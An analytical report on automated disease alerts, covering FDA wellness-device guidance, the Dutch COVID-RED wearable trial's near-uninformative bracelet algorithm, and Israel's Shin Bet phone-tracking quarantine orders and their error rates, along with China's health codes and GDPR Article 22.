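In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but leaves low-risk wellness products largely alone. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in January, a wearable sensor can count as a wellness product if it is non-invasive and its maker intends it only for wellness. It loses that status if its maker intends it for screening, diagnosis or alerts about a disease, if its advertising or screens refer to specific diseases, or if it recommends or requires a specific clinical action.

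A wellness product may still tell users that seeing a health professional might help. The notice must not name a disease, describe the reading as abnormal or include a clinical threshold. FDA officials discussed the wording at a public briefing in February, for which Roberts and Deoras (2026) prepared the slides, *Refresh on General Wellness*. In the transcript, the FDA gives an example of acceptable wording: "Your resting heart rate was high over the past few days." The notice could then suggest checking with a doctor if the result was unexpected. A product may trigger such a notice at 100 beats per minute, a common clinical limit, as long as it does not show that number. It should not use colours or sounds to mark a reading as abnormal, so a red alert like Stanford's might not qualify.

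The validation rules are also light. Products that display values like those used in clinics, such as blood pressure, should have evidence that the values are accurate. The FDA encourages companies to publish that evidence but sets no specific requirements for it. Accurate heart-rate readings would not show that an alert based on them can identify an infection. According to the guidance, a product's inclusion under the policy does not establish that it is safe or effective.

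Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds a few ambiguities in the guidance that may be hard to resolve in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the guidance does not specifically address products that use AI, which include Symptom Radar. Oura's references to colds and flu also seem hard to reconcile with the restriction on naming diseases, although the company states that the ring is not a medical device. Such a statement does not always satisfy the FDA, which sent a warning letter in July 2025 to WHOOP, another maker of wearables, about a feature that estimated blood pressure (Chen, 2026).

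An alert that told wearers to take a COVID-19 test or to isolate would probably fall outside the wellness policy, because it would name a disease and require a specific response to it. But whether the policy applies depends on what the maker intends, so if an employer sent home everyone with "major signs" of strain, it would be relying on an alert that the maker never had to validate for detecting infection.

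## The COVID-RED randomised trial in the Netherlands

In COVID-RED, a trial with 17,825 adults in the Netherlands, researchers asked all participants for blood samples, whether or not they had received an alert, so that they could find infections that a study like Northwell's would miss. They also compared an alert system that used data from a bracelet and participants' reported symptoms with one that used only the symptoms. Onderzoek met Mensen's *Remote Early Detection of SARS-CoV-2 infections*, the trial's entry in a Dutch register, records the hypothesis that adding the bracelet would make detection better and earlier.

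### From a fertility bracelet to a red alert

Participants wore an Ava bracelet, made for tracking fertility, while they slept. Every 10 seconds it recorded breathing rate, heart rate, heart rate variability, skin temperature and blood flow in the skin. When they woke, they transferred the data to a phone app and entered any symptoms, along with anything that might have affected the readings, such as alcohol or medication.

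A recurrent neural network, a type of model suited to sequences of data, checked the sensor readings for departures from the wearer's baseline. Each day it combined the readings with the reported symptoms to estimate the probability of infection. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the app showed a red alert and advised a COVID-19 test. The symptom-only system gave a red alert to anyone who reported certain symptoms, in line with Dutch testing policy at the time.

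Zwiers and colleagues' preference for sensitivity over specificity is defensible when an alert leads only to a test, because an unnecessary test usually does less harm than an infected person who keeps meeting others. However, early plans for the app went beyond testing. The trial protocol, *A prospective, randomized, single-blinded, crossover trial* (Brakenhoff, Franks and colleagues, 2021), describes three messages, one of which would have told people to isolate if the system detected "some changes" in their symptoms or readings. *COVID-RED*, the page about the €9.6 million project from its funder, IHI, also mentions feedback on whether to isolate. The 2025 article on the results illustrates only two messages, one for an unlikely infection and one for a red alert.

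### Blinding and blood tests

The trial began with a learning phase of up to three months, in which the system established each person's baseline. Participants then used each of the two alert systems for three months, in random order.

Everyone wore the bracelet and completed the symptom diary throughout, without knowing whether the bracelet data affected their alerts. This blinding prevented people from taking more tests because they trusted the bracelet, for example. The manufacturer and some study staff knew. Participants could probably have guessed too, since an alert on a morning when they had reported no symptoms could only have come from the bracelet system.

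The main analysis used only the second period, when an improved version of the algorithm was running. It therefore compared two separate groups instead of comparing each participant with themselves, as the crossover design would have allowed.

Participants took four finger-prick blood samples at home, one at the start, one after the learning phase and one after each of the two periods. If the last sample contained antibodies, the laboratory checked the one before it. A change from negative to positive meant that the person had caught the virus during the second period, even if they had never noticed. Vaccination also produces antibodies against the virus's spike protein, so the laboratory added a test for antibodies that only infection produces, which target another viral protein, the nucleocapsid.

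These blood tests detected most of the infections. In the bracelet group, 129 people in the main analysis were infected, but only 27 had a positive virus test that Zwiers and colleagues could use to study the timing of alerts. A trial that relied on virus tests alone might have missed about four in five infections. But a blood test cannot show when in the three months an infection happened.

### One in five participants in the main analysis

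The main analysis included 3,811 (21%) of the 17,825 people randomised. To be included, participants had to have no reported infection before the second period, provide the necessary blood samples, and both wear the bracelet and complete the diary often enough. The original plan required at least 80% compliance, which would have left only 16% of participants. The team lowered the requirement to 60% at a blinded data review and published the results for the 80% requirement in a supplement.

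Dropout accounts for less than half of the loss. *Increasing Retention in a Large-Scale Decentralized Clinical Trial* (Zwiers, Veen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80.4% of participants were still enrolled after six months and 68.5% at the end. In the first six months, 28.3% of retired people left, compared with 16.8% of those working full-time or nearly full-time. The team sent reminder emails with virtual medals and, before the second period, decided to telephone vaccinated pensioners, who were at high risk of leaving. After the calls, 11.4% of that group dropped out, compared with 14.8% of all those still enrolled at the start of the period. The two groups differed in other ways, so the calls may not have caused the difference in dropout.

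The people in the main analysis were about 51 years old on average, compared with 46 for everyone enrolled, and 73% were women. They were also unusually diligent, so a system for the general public would have to cope with many more nights without data. Even these users' alerts contained little information.

### Three months of alerts

The table counts a person as flagged if they had at least one red alert in the second period.

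| | Bracelet and symptoms | Symptoms alone |
|---|---|---|
| Infected and flagged | 128 | 51 |
| Infected and missed | 1 | 59 |
| Uninfected and flagged | 1,777 | 623 |
| Uninfected and unflagged | 14 | 1,158 |
| Base rate | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| Sensitivity | 99.2% | 46.4% |
| Specificity | 0.8% | 65.0% |
| PPV | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The bracelet algorithm flagged 128 of the 129 infected people, but it also flagged 1,777 of the 1,791 uninfected people. Of the 1,905 people with an alert, 6.7% were infected, the same share as among all 1,920 people in the group. An alert therefore left the probability of infection unchanged. The absence of an alert was no more informative, because 14 of the 15 people without one (93.3%) were uninfected, also the same share as in the whole group.

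Zwiers and colleagues also analysed a larger set of 4,619 people, who had to comply with only one of the two tasks, wearing the bracelet or completing the diary. The likelihood ratios were almost the same as in the smaller set, at 0.98 for the bracelet algorithm and 1.29 for the symptom rule.

The symptom rule was only slightly informative. Its likelihood ratio was 1.3 (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 1.6), and an alert raised the probability of infection only from 5.8% to 7.6%. The rule missed more than half of the infected people, and some of its 51 correct alerts were probably coincidences, since 35% of uninfected people had an alert within the same three months. If alerts from other causes were equally common among infected people, the infection itself triggered an alert in only about one case in six. Most infections therefore passed without a useful warning from symptoms, which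 was the problem the bracelet was supposed to solve.

False alerts accumulate over three months, so the daily signal could be useful even with a likelihood ratio of 1 over that period, which makes the single-day results important.

### The same alerts, day by day

For the daily analysis, Zwiers and colleagues counted a person as infected from three days before symptom onset until the day of onset, and as uninfected on all other days. Their first definition of infection included only people with a positive virus test. Their second also included people whose blood tests showed an infection. For these people, the researchers counted illness as starting on the first day in the period with reported COVID-19 symptoms.

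| Definition and alert system | People | Infected days flagged | Other days flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus tests only: bracelet and symptoms | 6 | 9 of 20 (45%) | 156 of 252 (62%) | 0.73 |
| Virus tests only: symptoms alone | 7 | 9 of 27 (33%) | 17 of 271 (6%) | 5.3 |
| Blood tests added: bracelet and symptoms | 17 | 33 of 64 (52%) | 275 of 551 (50%) | 1.03 |
| Blood tests added: symptoms alone | 19 | 21 of 74 (28%) | 18 of 641 (3%) | 10.1 |

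Under the first definition, the bracelet algorithm flagged a smaller share of infected days than of other days. This result comes from only six people, and four more flagged days among the 20 infected days would have reversed it, so it is not evidence that infection was less likely on days with an alert. The second definition includes more people, but its infection dates are less certain because a cold early in the period could have been counted as the start of a COVID-19 infection that happened weeks later. Under this definition, the algorithm gave an alert on about half of infected days and about half of other days.

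The method favoured the symptom rule, which had much better ratios of 5.3 and 10.1, because the researchers dated the start of illness from the same symptom diary that the rule used to generate alerts. A person who entered a cough was likely to get an alert that day, and that day counted as infected by definition. With four infected days per person, a rule that flagged only the day symptoms started would have a sensitivity of 25%. The symptom rule's sensitivities were 33% and 28%, so it gave little or no warning before people felt ill.

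Nearly everyone in the daily analysis seems to have been infected at some point, since the infected days average three or four per person. They may therefore still have been ill on some of the other days. That would make the false-alert rates too high, but it could hardly explain alerts on half of all days.

The bracelet algorithm received the same symptom reports as the symptom rule, so it could have done equally well by using them alone. The way it combined them with the bracelet's readings evidently obscured what information the symptoms contained.

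### Why a seven-day lead is not early detection

The trial's most encouraging result concerns timing. For the 27 people in the bracelet group with a positive virus test, Zwiers and colleagues looked for the first red alert in the week before the test. They then calculated when the symptom rule would have alerted the same people. The median was seven days before the test for the bracelet algorithm and zero for the symptom rule, a statistically significant difference. (The article's abstract gives the two numbers in the opposite order.)

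The search went back only seven days, so a median of seven, the highest possible value, means that at least half of the 27 people had an alert on the first day examined. An algorithm that gave everyone an alert every day would have produced the same median without detecting anything. Random alerts on 62% of days, the false-alert rate under the first definition, would also produce it, because about 62% of people would have an alert on the first day.

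A lead of seven days is also hard to explain biologically. Zwiers and colleagues cite an average of 6.57 days between infection and symptoms. If someone tested positive on the day their symptoms began, an alert seven days before the test would, on average, have come before the infection. If they tested a day or two later, the alert would have come within about two days of infection, when the virus would have had little time to affect heart rate or temperature.

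Testing whether the algorithm detected anything early would require comparing the week before a positive test with ordinary weeks from the same people. The daily results suggest that the first alert would also come on the first day of most ordinary weeks, in which case the apparent lead would disappear.

Zwiers and colleagues acknowledge that frequent false alerts made an alert more likely on any given day and so contributed to the earlier warnings. Other accounts are less careful. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's report to its European funders, describes the bracelet algorithm as "superior in the overall and early detection" of infections and presents the low specificity as a trade-off for higher sensitivity. Contagion's *Early Detection of COVID-19 Infection?* (2025) lists the seven-day lead among its key points as a success and the false positives as a separate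 problem, although the false positives can account for the whole lead.

Even a true early warning would have been of limited use among so many false ones. Of the 129 infected people in the bracelet group, 128 had an alert at some point, but only 27 had a positive virus test in the timing analysis. Participants who saw an alert every other morning could not tell which day to take a test, and many may have stopped responding. The trial's registered outcomes also did not include infections among participants' contacts, so the trial could not show whether an early alert protected anyone else.

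### The pilot study's 68%

The trial grew out of COVI-GAPP, a pilot study in Liechtenstein that seemed to show the bracelet could detect infections before symptoms. The pilot, reported by Risch, Grossmann and colleagues (2022) in *Investigation of the use of a sensor bracelet for the presymptomatic detection*, enrolled 1,163 people with an average age of 44. Of these, 127 caught COVID-19, and 66 had worn the bracelet long enough before their symptoms for their data to be useful in training the algorithm. The algorithm used breathing rate and skin temperature from sequences of eight nights. In the group set aside for testing, it identified 68% of infections two days before symptoms.

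The article's abstract omits the specificity, which was 36%. The network flagged 68% of the infected sequences and 64% of the healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. The trial's result was therefore close to what the pilot had shown before the team began to analyse thousands of participants. BMJ's press release, *Wearable activity trackers + AI can pick up presymptomatic COVID-19*, made the 68% easier to misread by using "accuracy" to mean sensitivity.

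Even the ratio of 1.06 may be too high. The test group contained only about 20 people, all of whom were infected at some point, so the healthy sequences came from the weeks before their illness. The researchers also trained the network ten times on different random splits and reported the run with the best score. The test results made up 30% of that score, so they were not an independent check of the chosen model.

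Risch and colleagues responded to the objection that about half of the bracelet's positive results were false. They argued that the bracelet would still be an improvement because only about 15% of routine tests on people with symptoms were positive. However, the reported figures imply that about half of the sequences in the test group were infected, so random positive results would also have been right about half the time. Among outpatients, a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 1.06 would raise the probability of infection from 15% to only about 16%.

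One possible explanation for the large number of alerts is how the pilot's researchers trained the network. Healthy sequences outnumbered infected ones, so they duplicated the infected ones until the two types were roughly equal in number. A network trained on such data produces probabilities that are right when half of all sequences are infected. They counted any probability above 0.5 as an infection, which with equal numbers means any likelihood ratio above 1, so the network would flag any sequence that looked even slightly more like infection than health. COVID-RED's first algorithm used the pilot's 66 cases, although the trial team later retrained it with new data and chose its own threshold.

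The physical changes were also small. In the pilot, heart rate before symptoms averaged only 1 beat a minute above baseline, and skin temperature was 0.18 °C above it. Breathing rate did not rise significantly until people felt ill. A typical person's heart rate varies by more than 1 beat a minute from day to day, so such a small rise is hard to distinguish from the effect of a bad night's sleep.

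### Proposed remedies and the cost of general use

Zwiers and colleagues suggest several improvements, starting with a better threshold. One way to choose it is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and equals zero for an alert that carries no information. In the daily analysis with blood tests, the index was 0.02 for the bracelet algorithm and 0.26 for the symptom rule.

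A different threshold can help only if infected days generally receive higher scores than uninfected ones. The usual measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen infected day scores higher than a randomly chosen uninfected day. The researchers could not calculate the AUC because the model's outputs were proprietary. They argue that it would not have changed their conclusion. That is true for the alerts participants received, but the AUC is needed to judge whether a better threshold exists.

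The Youden index also gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and one of specificity. In a population of 100,000 with a base rate of 0.5%, a percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to 5 infected people and a percentage point of specificity to 995 uninfected people. A threshold chosen with the index could therefore produce far too many false alerts.

The second proposal is to test participants for several viruses and use the results to train the algorithm to distinguish COVID-19 from influenza or a cold. Zwiers told Contagion that some people with false alerts may have had another illness, but that testing for many infections outside a study would be too expensive. Other infections probably explain only a small share of the false alerts, since few people are ill on half of all days.

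The researchers also recommend adjusting the alert threshold to the infection rate. They kept the algorithm fixed within each period to measure its performance, but a system in regular use could learn continuously and require stronger evidence when infections are rare. For half of all alerts to be correct, an alert needs a likelihood ratio of 19 at a base rate of 5% and 199 at a base rate of 0.5%. The best likelihood ratio in the trial was about 10 for the symptom rule and about 1 for the bracelet algorithm.

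The researchers have since developed a third version of the algorithm using data from the whole trial, and plan to publish its results separately. According to CORDIS, the final version relied mainly on increases in breathing rate and heart rate in the days before an alert, but still tended to overestimate infections. Zwiers suggested adapting future versions to hospital and care-home staff, who could infect vulnerable patients. A higher base rate in such a group would raise the PPV, but an alert with a likelihood ratio of 1 is uninformative at any base rate.

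Korkmaz, Hansen and Kjellberg carried out an economic evaluation of the trial in 2023. According to Zwiers and colleagues' summary, it found that giving the bracelet and algorithm to the general population would probably not be cost-effective, partly because of the low specificity. At the bracelet's retail price of $279, equipping the 1,920 people in the bracelet group would cost about $536,000, or roughly $4,150 for each person infected during the three months, excluding the cost of tests. Bulk purchases and longer use would reduce the cost per infection, but testing people at random would have found infections just as efficiently without bracelets.

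## Israel's quarantine orders by text message

Israel's quarantine orders relied on the location of people's phones, not on symptoms or readings from a wearable device. The orders were legally binding, whereas COVID-RED's alerts only advised people to take a test. If the automated system inferred that someone had been near a case, that person could be confined at home for up to two weeks. Israel sent such orders to hundreds of thousands of people. The system made many errors, and it issued orders faster than staff could correct the mistaken ones.

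The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, made the inferences, and the Health Ministry sent the orders. The fullest official account is an audit in the State Comptroller of Israel's interim report, *The State of Israel Response to the COVID-19 Crisis* (October 2020).

### From phone records to an order

In the first wave, confirmed cases rose from half a dozen to 178 within two weeks, according to Cahane's (2021) law review article on signals intelligence, *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem*. On 15 March 2020, the government authorised the Shin Bet to help trace contacts. The Shin Bet did this from 17 March to 8 June and again from 1 July, when infections were rising, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*.

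Brookings' *How Israel's COVID-19 mass surveillance operation works* describes a classified database, known as "the Tool", that the Shin Bet had already maintained for 18 years. It holds phone company records on everyone who uses telecom services in Israel. The records include each device's location, the antenna zone it connects to, its browsing history, and its calls and text messages, though not their content. Few senior politicians knew that the Tool existed until the government used it against the virus.

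The State Comptroller of Israel (2020) sets out the steps from a positive test to an order:

1. The Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet each new patient's name, identity number, date of diagnosis and, if it had one, phone number.
2. A largely automated process searched for phones that had been near the patient's phone in the previous 14 days and worked out when each contact's quarantine should end.
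3. The Shin Bet returned a spreadsheet with the contacts' names, dates of birth and phone numbers, and the date and hour of their last contact with the patient.
4. The ministry sent each contact a text message.
5. The ministry handled appeals and passed a few of them to the Shin Bet.

The message told recipients that, according to a "technological epidemiological investigation", they had been near a coronavirus patient on a given date at a given hour. They had to quarantine immediately until a stated date. The message also gave a phone number for queries and objections. It presented an estimate as fact, and the Comptroller recommended that the ministry reconsider the wording so that it reflected the location findings more accurately.

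By the summer, the Shin Bet could find the contacts of about 900 patients in eight hours, and the ministry took a median of five more hours to send the messages. But tracing could not start until patients' test results came back, which took an average of three and a half days, according to Shin Bet staff.

### Why phones near a patient were a poor guide to contact

The ministry defined close contact as about 15 minutes within two metres of a patient, the same rule that Britain used. At a meeting on 11 March, ministry officials said they needed locations accurate to two metres. They warned that imprecise data that included people who had not been close to a patient would not help them. The State Comptroller found that the capabilities the Shin Bet assigned to the task were not that accurate. In its own review of the first round, the Shin Bet concluded that its team had not carried out the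 task as the government had defined it.

The system's true accuracy is secret. If, for example, it could place phones only to within 20 metres of each other, it would have to search an area 100 times larger than a circle with a two-metre radius. In a crowded street or shopping centre, most of the people in that area would never have been within two metres of the patient.

Officials told Reuters that the technology could not detect differences in height, so it could flag people above or below a patient in a multi-storey building (Ynetnews' *How some Israelis dodge COVID-19 tracking*). One patient at home could therefore put neighbours on several floors into quarantine. A phone's location also doesn't show whether a wall separated two people or whether they wore masks, which the government had made compulsory in public in April.

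Some errors came from the phone numbers in patients' files. Laboratories and health insurers had collected them to deliver test results, so a number sometimes belonged to a relative, a doctor or the manager of a care home. A search based on such a number would find people who had been near that person instead of the patient. Of 205,841 patient records that the ministry sent between July and late September, 23% had no phone number. The Shin Bet also chose not to trace the contacts of children under 14.

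Sources familiar with the technology told Israeli media that the Shin Bet normally combined it with other methods and could not be expected to achieve complete accuracy with it alone (Ynetnews). On 22 March 2020, five days after the programme began, the Shin Bet's deputy head noted that the ministry was relying on the service's results without questioning people further. He asked his staff to tell the ministry that each result needed either a follow-up investigation or a coronavirus test. Four months later, the ministry was still sending orders based on location alone.

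### Mistaken notices

Public debate about the programme's accuracy confused false alerts, which went to people who were not infected, with mistaken notices, which went to people who had not been in close contact with a patient. Better location data would reduce mistaken notices, but even perfect data would leave many false alerts, because most real contacts were not infected.

These figures concern mistaken notices:

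| Date | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First week after the July 2020 renewal | About 12,000 of 70,949 messages | Successful appeals |
| 1 July to 26 August 2020 | 108,262 releases | Successful appeals, including duplicates |
| Late August 2020 | About 16% | Officials' figure, basis not given |
| End of 2020 | At least 100,000 people | Outside analysis of official data |
| January 2021 | Almost 400,000 people | A Supreme Court judge's figure, basis not given |

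Ayelet Grinbaum, a Health Ministry official, gave the 12,000 figure to a parliamentary committee. About a third of the people messaged that week appealed, and the ministry released 54% of those who appealed, equal to about 17% of all the messages sent (The Jerusalem Post's *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*).

The officials' rate of 16% was probably also based on successful appeals. Ynetnews reported that about 80,000 people a week had received notices since 1 July, which makes roughly 640,000 in eight weeks. The State Comptroller of Israel (2020), in a separate chapter on contact tracing, counted 173,927 objections over those weeks. The ministry accepted 108,262 of them (62%), rejected 13% and closed most of the rest for other reasons. The accepted objections would be about 17% of the notices, close to the officials' rate.

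Successful appeals are an unreliable measure of mistaken notices. The ministry released people who declared that they had kept at least two metres away and that both they and the patient had worn masks. Some may have lied, while others with a good case never appealed or could not reach the hotline. The Shin Bet estimated that almost all successful appeals rested on such declarations and did not necessarily reveal a location error. That defence is weak because someone who truthfully reported standing four metres away was not a close contact, and the system could not distinguish that person from someone who was.

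The outside estimate of at least 100,000 people came from Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute, a think tank. It appeared in *Israel's virus surveillance tool tests its democratic norms* (2021), an article that Israel Hayom published in early January and Arab News also carried. The ministry's own count of releases had already passed 100,000 by late August, so the estimate did not contradict the official account. Justice Isaac Amit's figure of almost 400,000 is much harder to assess. All Israel News' *Abuse of power?* (2021) quotes him as adding that if each person took three days to get released, the economy lost 1.2 million workdays. He therefore seems to have been counting successful appeals too, though he treated everyone as a worker and every day as a working day.

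### False alerts

In the ministry's figures for July to the end of 2020, 46,000 of the 950,000 people quarantined through phone tracking turned out to be infected, a PPV of 4.8%. The other 95% had no confirmed infection, so the 16% is not the share of quarantined people who were uninfected. Of the 900,000 people quarantined through contact tracing by human investigators, 63,000 (7%) turned out to be infected.

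The Comptroller found a much larger gap between the two methods. Up to 3 August 2020, 3.5% of the contacts identified by the Shin Bet tested positive (3.0% in the first round and 3.8% in the second). The service later reported that the rate had improved to 4.6%, or 7.3% after adjusting for relatives and duplicates. Over roughly the same summer months, 23.9% of the contacts found by interviewing patients tested positive.

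Comparing these rates directly is unfair to the Shin Bet, an objection that both the service and the ministry raised. The Shin Bet's lists left out patients' close relatives, who were likely to quarantine anyway and were infected more often than other contacts, while the interview figures included them. The Comptroller accepted that this explained part of the gap, but not all.

The totals in the two audit chapters can be used to separate the people found by only one method from those found by both. The table covers 1 July to 26 August 2020.

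| How people were identified | People | Later diagnosed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews only | 132,762 | 28,043 | 21% |
| Phone tracking only | 394,701 | 20,792 | 5% |
| Both | 39,499 | 13,177 | 33% |

For every infected person found only by phone tracking, about 18 other people received a quarantine order but were never diagnosed. That is a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 5%, though the true figure could be higher because some infections may have gone untested. Contact alerts from Britain's later app had a similar PPV of 6%, but most of them were advice rather than orders.

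A phone match gave some indication of who was infected. About 0.9% of Israel's 9 million residents were diagnosed during those eight weeks, compared with 5% of the people flagged only by phone tracking. The difference may be partly because people who received an order were more likely to get tested or lived in areas with more infection.

The ministry's figures for the end of the year are hard to reconcile with those for the summer. If both are right, only about 3% of the people traced through interviews after August were infected, compared with 24% before. A change in how the ministry counted contacts or infections seems more likely than such a large drop. Shwartz Altshuler also disputed the ministry's figures and concluded from her own analysis that phone tracking had found far fewer infected people than human tracers had. Phone tracking had the lower PPV in every comparison, but the size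 of the gap is uncertain.

Of the 598,207 people Israel confirmed as infected between the start of the tracking and 27 January 2021, tracers or the Shin Bet had previously identified only 48% as contacts (State Comptroller of Israel (2021)).

### What the orders did to people

Some of the early notices were wrong. One woman was told she had been exposed to a patient in a hospital delivery room, although she was not pregnant and said she had not been near one. A man received an order to quarantine in Israel while he was in London. Another was told he had spent a night in the same room as a patient, but said he had been asleep at home (Israel Hayom's *Israelis sue government for forcing them into quarantine* (2020)).

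More than 30,000 people received messages in a single weekend that July, and many of those who tried to report a mistake could not get through to the hotline. The health minister, Yuli Edelstein, apologised for the backlog and promised more staff. An appeal could take several days, and the order stayed in force until the ministry had decided, so an uninfected person could lose days in quarantine even if the appeal succeeded. Anyone who left home in the meantime risked a large fine or jail.

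Many recipients also lost pay. A Facebook group called "Shin Bet tracking victims" planned a class action over lost workdays and income, and Israeli media reported that some people were suing the state. *Self-Isolation Compliance in the COVID-19 Era Influenced by Compensation*, a 2020 survey by Bodas and Peleg, suggests that losing income can make people less willing to quarantine. In the survey, 94% of Israeli respondents said they would comply with a quarantine order if the state compensated them for lost wages, but fewer than 57% said they would if it did not. These were stated intentions, not observed behaviour.

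Quarantine can also harm mental health. *The psychological impact of quarantine and how to reduce it* (Brooks and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 24 studies, mainly from earlier outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola. Most reported harmful effects, including symptoms of post-traumatic stress, confusion and anger. Longer quarantine, financial loss and poor information were among the causes of distress. The review recommended keeping quarantine as short as possible and explaining clearly why it was necessary. People who received Israel's messages could hardly get such an explanation, since neither they nor the ministry's hotline staff could inspect the evidence.

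Some people soon began to avoid phone tracing by switching their phones to airplane mode in public or using prepaid SIM cards. Reuters had only anecdotal evidence of how common this was, but the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, called it a problem. A district doctor in southern Israel reported in June 2020 that some patients also gave human tracers unreliable information to keep their contacts out of quarantine. Patients named an average of 3.4 contacts to Health Ministry investigators and 4.9 to military investigators, although the commander of the military's tracing unit thought about 20 was realistic with the methods available. Unnecessary quarantine orders give people another reason to withhold contacts, including infected ones.

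The system was also open to deliberate abuse. In January 2021, police arrested an external contractor at the Health Ministry on suspicion of sending his former partner into quarantine four times over several months. According to All Israel News, he sent her official messages stating that she had been close to a patient. Her repeated appeals eventually raised suspicions. Recipients could not tell an invented contact from one that the Shin Bet had found, and false messages were harder to expose because the method was secret.

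### The case for tracking

Israel had few alternatives in March 2020. The Health Ministry employed only 27 epidemiological nurses before the pandemic. Even in September, it had one investigator for every 9,000 residents, compared with one for every 4,000 in Germany. The State Comptroller sampled 76 interviews in Jerusalem in June and July and found that about 64% began more than four days after the positive result.

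Interviews also depend on memory and cooperation. A patient cannot name the strangers on a bus or at a synagogue service, and the government argued that only phone records could find them. It also said a voluntary app would be useless for the half a million ultra-Orthodox Israelis who did not own smartphones. The ministry warned in April 2020 that without the Shin Bet it would miss at least a third of the people who would become ill and infectious. Yoav Kisch, the deputy health minister, later told a parliamentary committee that the tool saved lives.

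The summer figures support this argument. Of the 83,346 people diagnosed between 1 July and 26 August, 20,792, or about a quarter, had been identified as contacts only by phone tracking. If they stayed at home while infectious, the orders must have prevented some transmission. The amount is unknown, because many contacts may have infected others before a message arrived, and the head of the Shin Bet complained that nobody was enforcing quarantine properly.

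The case for phone tracking also weakened over time. All Israel News reported that it found between 20% and 30% of all patients in July 2020, but 9% in January 2021. By then, the government had had months to train investigators and build alternatives.

One alternative was to use location data to prompt an interview instead of a quarantine order. The Comptroller recommended combining the two methods, and in September 2020 the ministry was considering a pilot in which investigators would receive the Shin Bet's findings. The PPV of 33% among people found by both methods suggests that this could have cut unnecessary quarantine sharply, though the figure may partly reflect longer contact with the people patients remember. Requiring both methods to agree would also have missed the strangers whom only phone tracking could find. Testing those strangers quickly would have been a better way to keep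 the benefit of phone tracking.

The other alternative was a voluntary app, HaMagen ("the Shield"), which compared users' movements with those of patients. The ministry relaunched it in July 2020 with Bluetooth to measure proximity more precisely. It had about 900,000 users in early August, below the official target of 1.68 million, and in one week more people removed it than installed it. The Shin Bet argued that no such tool would be useful unless the government required everyone in public to use it. Shwartz Altshuler and her colleague Rachel Aridor Hershkowitz pointed out that the ministry had never treated the app as a real substitute and launched it with little publicity.

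### Appeals and legal limits

The government first authorised the tracking by a cabinet decision and emergency regulations. In April 2020, the Supreme Court accepted that the emergency justified this, but required the government to pass a law if it wanted to continue. The law passed in July limited the tracking in several ways:

- The Shin Bet could not contact citizens or enforce quarantine.
- It had to store the data separately and delete it after 14 days.
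- The government had to show that no suitable alternative existed, and parliament's Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee had to review each declaration, which could last no more than 21 days.
- People had a right to have their case reviewed, and the ministry had to consider their own account of where they had been.

These rules were stricter than those for the Shin Bet's ordinary use of the database, which needs no court approval. The Comptroller still found four breaches, including research on people who were neither patients nor contacts, and an automatic backup that preserved files the service should have deleted. He described them as isolated departures and credited the service with reporting and correcting problems. Israel's Privacy Protection Authority objected to the tracking itself, because it considered tracking innocent residents disproportionate when less intrusive alternatives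 were available.

People's main protection was the right to appeal, but for weeks there were too few staff to make it effective. The Shin Bet's deputy head described the hotline's response in July as slow and partial, and complained that the ministry was releasing many people from quarantine without checking any data. Between 1 July and 19 August, the ministry referred only 528 appeals to the Shin Bet, which alone could re-examine the location record.

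This form of appeal could keep uninfected people at home if they could not get through, and release infected people if they gave the right answers. If the people released were infected as often as others flagged only by phone tracking, up to about 5,700 of the 108,262 releases would have been of infected people. The true number was probably lower, because many of those released had kept their distance and some of the releases were duplicates. By October, the ministry had introduced an online form that could cancel an order immediately, which shortened unjustified quarantine but still relied on what people reported. A prompt test would have given the ministry better evidence, although a negative result soon after exposure cannot rule out an infection that is still developing.

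On 1 March 2021, the Supreme Court ended the mass tracking, ruling that from 14 March the government could track only patients who refused to cooperate with human tracers. NPR's *Israel's Supreme Court Ends Spy Agency Cellphone Tracking Of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) reports that the judges feared the surveillance could become permanent and considered human tracers more effective. Amit wrote that Israel was the only Western democracy to have enlisted its secret service against the virus.

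Despite the ruling, the government planned to track the phones of confirmed patients again about a year after the Comptroller's report. The Comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, objected that the tracking had not been efficient enough and that many people had isolated unnecessarily (Ynetnews' *Comptroller says Shin Bet phone tracking 'not efficient'*).

### China's health codes and European law

China went further than Israel by using automated decisions to control everyday movement. People's phones showed a green, yellow or red health code based on data such as travel, contacts and test results. People often needed a green code to enter shops, offices or public transport, and a red one could mean quarantine. AlgorithmWatch's *ADM systems and the COVID-19 pandemic in Israel* quotes a comparison that places Israel between China, which imposed its system on all citizens, and Asian democracies such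 as South Korea and Taiwan, where civilian agencies ran the tracking.

In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used health codes to stop a protest. Several rural banks had frozen customers' savings, and depositors who travelled to the city to demand their money found that their codes had turned red. An official investigation later confirmed that 1,317 depositors had received red codes without a public-health reason, and the city disciplined five officials. A more accurate algorithm would not have helped them, because officials deliberately overrode it, as the Israeli contractor is alleged to have done in one person's case.

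Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A legally binding quarantine order would clearly have legal effects. The rule could still apply if an official merely forwarded the computer's list, because regulators expect human involvement to be meaningful. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a health ministry might not escape Article 22 by having another agency make the inference.

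However, Article 22 lets a country authorise such orders by law if the law includes suitable measures to protect people's rights. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on health data. The GDPR also excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, so the use of an intelligence service could complicate its application. Israel's July 2020 law, with its right to a review, resembles the kind of authorisation that Article 22 allows. The article does not specify how quickly someone with access to the evidence must answer an appeal, or whether the order remains in force until then. Whether similar safeguards would protect people in practice would depend on such details.

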